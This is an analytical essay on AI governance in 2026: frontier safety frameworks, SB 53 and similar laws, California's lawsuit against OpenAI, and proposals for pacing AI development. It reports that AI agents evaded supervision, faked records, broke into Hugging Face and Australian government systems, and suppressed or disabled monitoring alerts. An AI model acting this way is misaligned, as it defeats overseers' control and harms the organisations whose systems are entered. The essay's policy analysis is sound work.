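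OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the first tier completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. In the second, it matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best experts and can gather resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

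The July attack on Hugging Face fits this scale badly. The agents showed little of the stealth that the second tier requires, but they still got past supervision because people at OpenAI missed warnings or let the work continue. A scale based on a model's skill at evading supervision can understate the danger when the supervision is poor.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had an explicit autonomy level, which a model would reach by acquiring resources on its own and using them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. The company later dropped that level. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an extension of the framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and it has warning levels for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024, when it turned its self-replication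 threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

Both companies moved away from self-replication as a threshold before Palisade's agents installed working copies on other servers. The change is defensible for models whose weights stay on a company's own machines, but less so for open-weight models.

### What a threshold triggers

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace.

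In two situations, Anthropic must still delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. Anthropic would then wait until its own safeguards were as good. Neither requirement covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to continue would be greatest, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

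If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It would have to give outside reviewers an almost unredacted risk report if the public version left out important information.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, points out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities, the highest level on its scale. About sixteen months later, OpenAI's Astra model approached that level for cyber-attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. OpenAI's willingness to pay that much shows that it is taking the problem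 seriously, but it was designing safeguards when the dangerous model was almost finished.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Once a model reaches certain warning levels, Google DeepMind also reviews the case for its safety before large internal deployments and public launches. Companies have therefore begun to deal with the danger that Stix and colleagues described in 2025, though outsiders see little of the results.

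Whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

These frameworks barely address power centralisation, and Anthropic's comes closest to doing so. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even insiders with the highest level of access from causing a catastrophe, with controls that restrict everyone up to the chief executive. The coups report recommends this safeguard to AI companies above all others. But it is one of the recommendations that Anthropic won't promise to follow if other developers don't. The chief executive is also one of the two people who decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the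 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, must approve that decision only if it relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks.

Anthropic must also share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can check whether the public version is misleading. Until July, everyone with regular clearance could read these reports, so fewer people can now make that check.

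The category closest to centralisation of power in OpenAI's governance framework is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democracy. It could cover a politician's use of ChatGPT to deceive voters. A president's use of obedient AI to replace his officials wouldn't fit any of the four categories.

### The wording of the laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or engaged in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That conduct must be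 a cyber-attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, largely follows California's text and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
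|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models, with most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Similar large developers | Companies that sign, for their most capable models on the EU market |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | Partly, for models on the market or on their way to it |
| Which harms count | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Much the same | Weapons, cyber-attack, manipulation, loss of control, and others the company identifies |
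| Is power centralisation named? | No | No | Only as an example of a risk to consider |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The California definition's clause on AI acting with "no meaningful human oversight" doesn't cover attacks that a person closely directs. It would cover an attack on a country's power grid that killed 60 people if AI agents carried it out unsupervised, but not if a general closely directed the agents, even if he used the blackout to take over the government. The law also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it wouldn't cover the uses of Claude that the Department of War demanded.

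SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" either. Feng and colleagues describe a bored approver who clicks "yes" without reading. That person is technically overseeing the agent, and a court would have to decide whether the oversight is meaningful.

Requiring a single incident excludes slow changes, such as a government losing interest in its citizens because AI firms pay most of its taxes. The hypothetical minister who used agents to discredit a court would cause no deaths and little property damage.

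SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. But a loss of control counts by itself only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, and the agents' faked records might or might not meet the deception test. New York will require reports within 72 hours. The EU code sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the July attack better, but most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

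These are mainly disclosure laws, and critics might reasonably doubt that publishing a document makes anyone safer. Saeri and colleagues cite some encouraging research from another field. After a British rule made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms. But emissions are easier to measure than the risk that a model will sabotage its successor, and disclosure can't embarrass a company over risks it isn't required to report.

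### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The 31-page complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to run tests in a flawed environment on models it knew were dangerous.

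IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. The first alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

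Beyond the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyber-attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

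OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The first point is a weak legal defence, since other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's. But it raises a fair question about whether such lawsuits discourage disclosure. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, and other companies may publish less if they see it sued over them. Compulsory reporting would reduce that problem, because companies would also face a legal risk if they didn't report.

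The state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misled customers instead. Even so, an order about testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines.

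Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although breaches of other laws can count as unlawful practices under the first. General laws on business practices don't require the state to show 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but they leave judges to decide what counts as adequate supervision of AI agents, with few precedents to guide them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The case is also some evidence against the fear that governments will stop restraining the AI firms that help fund them. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state still sued, perhaps because an elected attorney general cares less about tax revenue than a finance minister does.

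### The White House accord and the task force

The federal government has chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. If an auditor reported a serious problem to the board, the board could decide to do nothing.

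Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump hadn't said what powers it would have. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

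The task force's charter, as media reports describe it, is broad but gives it little authority. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. It has 120 days to report on these risks, on civil liberties and on the dangers of excessive regulation. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the task force will look at ways to improve the government's response using existing powers, so it can recommend a reporting law but can't impose one.

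Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Its defenders can reply that 120 days of study is better than a hasty law, and that the members' agencies already have real powers. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice-chairs, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices.

For power centralisation, the group's membership matters more than its timetable. Emil Michael, another vice-chair, and Pete Hegseth, a member, both took part in the attempt to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. It may produce good advice on rogue agents, but it is badly placed to examine the danger that a president might misuse AI.

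The accord may also be less voluntary than it looks, because the government had already made Anthropic withdraw two models and had cut it off as a military supplier. A government with that power can pressure a company that breaks a promise, or overlook the breach if the company is an ally. A law with published penalties would limit the discretion of both officials and companies.

### Pacing the frontier

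Stronger remedies could themselves centralise power, because someone has to decide how fast AI may develop and who may build it. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman promised to match it, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI.

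The case for coordination is that no company can safely slow down alone. Suppose two companies' models double in capability every four months, and the leader is one doubling ahead. If only the leader halves its pace, its rival catches up in eight months. If both halve their pace, the leader stays one doubling ahead, and everyone has twice as long to find faults in each generation.

The main objection to a shared slowdown is that it preserves the existing order, which suits whoever is ahead. Companies that agree to limit what they develop can look like a cartel, and they would probably need the government's permission to avoid breaking competition law. The officials who gave permission would gain influence over every company in the agreement. A developer outside it, perhaps one that releases open-weight models, could ignore the limit and catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that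 an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay one product, but doing so sets it back much less than falling behind for years would.

Embedded evaluators pose less of this danger because they spread knowledge without giving anyone the right to stop a competitor. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that such evaluators can find things a company has understated, but that the company may keep much of the evidence from the public.

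### Altman's three end states

Altman told an internal briefing that the race to superintelligence could end in three ways, according to unnamed sources cited by The Information. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises that report. The first outcome, which Altman reportedly prefers, is an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety rules, audit models before release and verify what the leading companies do.

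An inspectorate leaves several developers in place, so no single group gains exclusive access to the best systems. It might need to visit only a few countries at first, since the United States and China host most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. The inspectors would also have to examine the models that companies use internally before release.

Inspections are hard to enforce. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. AI would be harder to inspect than uranium, since a thief can copy a model without removing anything, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a secret project needs. An inspectorate strong enough to overcome these problems would hold a veto over a very valuable technology, and whoever controlled its appointments could use safety rules to keep rivals out. Publishing the inspectors' findings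 and letting developers appeal to an independent court would reduce this risk.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argue that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. Both ideas are reasonable, but a limit that binds every competitor needs someone to measure capability and punish those who exceed the limit.

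Altman's second end state is a merged project, which he named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had suggested an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The main AI companies would merge their research or run it through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries. This would end the race between those companies, and the consortium could delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start assisting a careful, like-minded project if it came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

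A consortium that built superintelligence would lack the features that make CERN a reassuring model. CERN publishes its results, and its discoveries give nobody military power. The consortium would have to protect its models from theft, and its members would depend on it for their defence. Foreign customers experienced such dependence on a small scale when Fable 5 was suspended in June. Forethought's objection to a single national project applies here too, because no independent developer would be left to check the consortium's models. A council of many governments would be harder for one leader to capture than a national project, but only if no member could take over the data centres on its own territory.

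In the third end state, one company's AI starts to improve itself, and the company becomes so rich that it can cut its rivals off from computing hardware, or "melt everyone else's GPUs", as quoted in The News International. Altman called this the Eliezer plan, after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said it was obviously terrible. The label is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky used destroying GPUs as an example of how drastic an act might have to be to stop others from building an AI that kills everyone, and he has since campaigned for an international ban on superintelligence.

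One serious argument for a large lead, a version of which appears in Anthropic's policy, is that a company with no close competitor has time to stop and check its work. Anthropic therefore promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. But outsiders could not make a company with such a lead keep its promise. Its home government might be able to, but then the head of that government would control the dominant system. Altman reportedly also told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. If every leading company reasons that way, one could become dominant even though none of them prefers that outcome.
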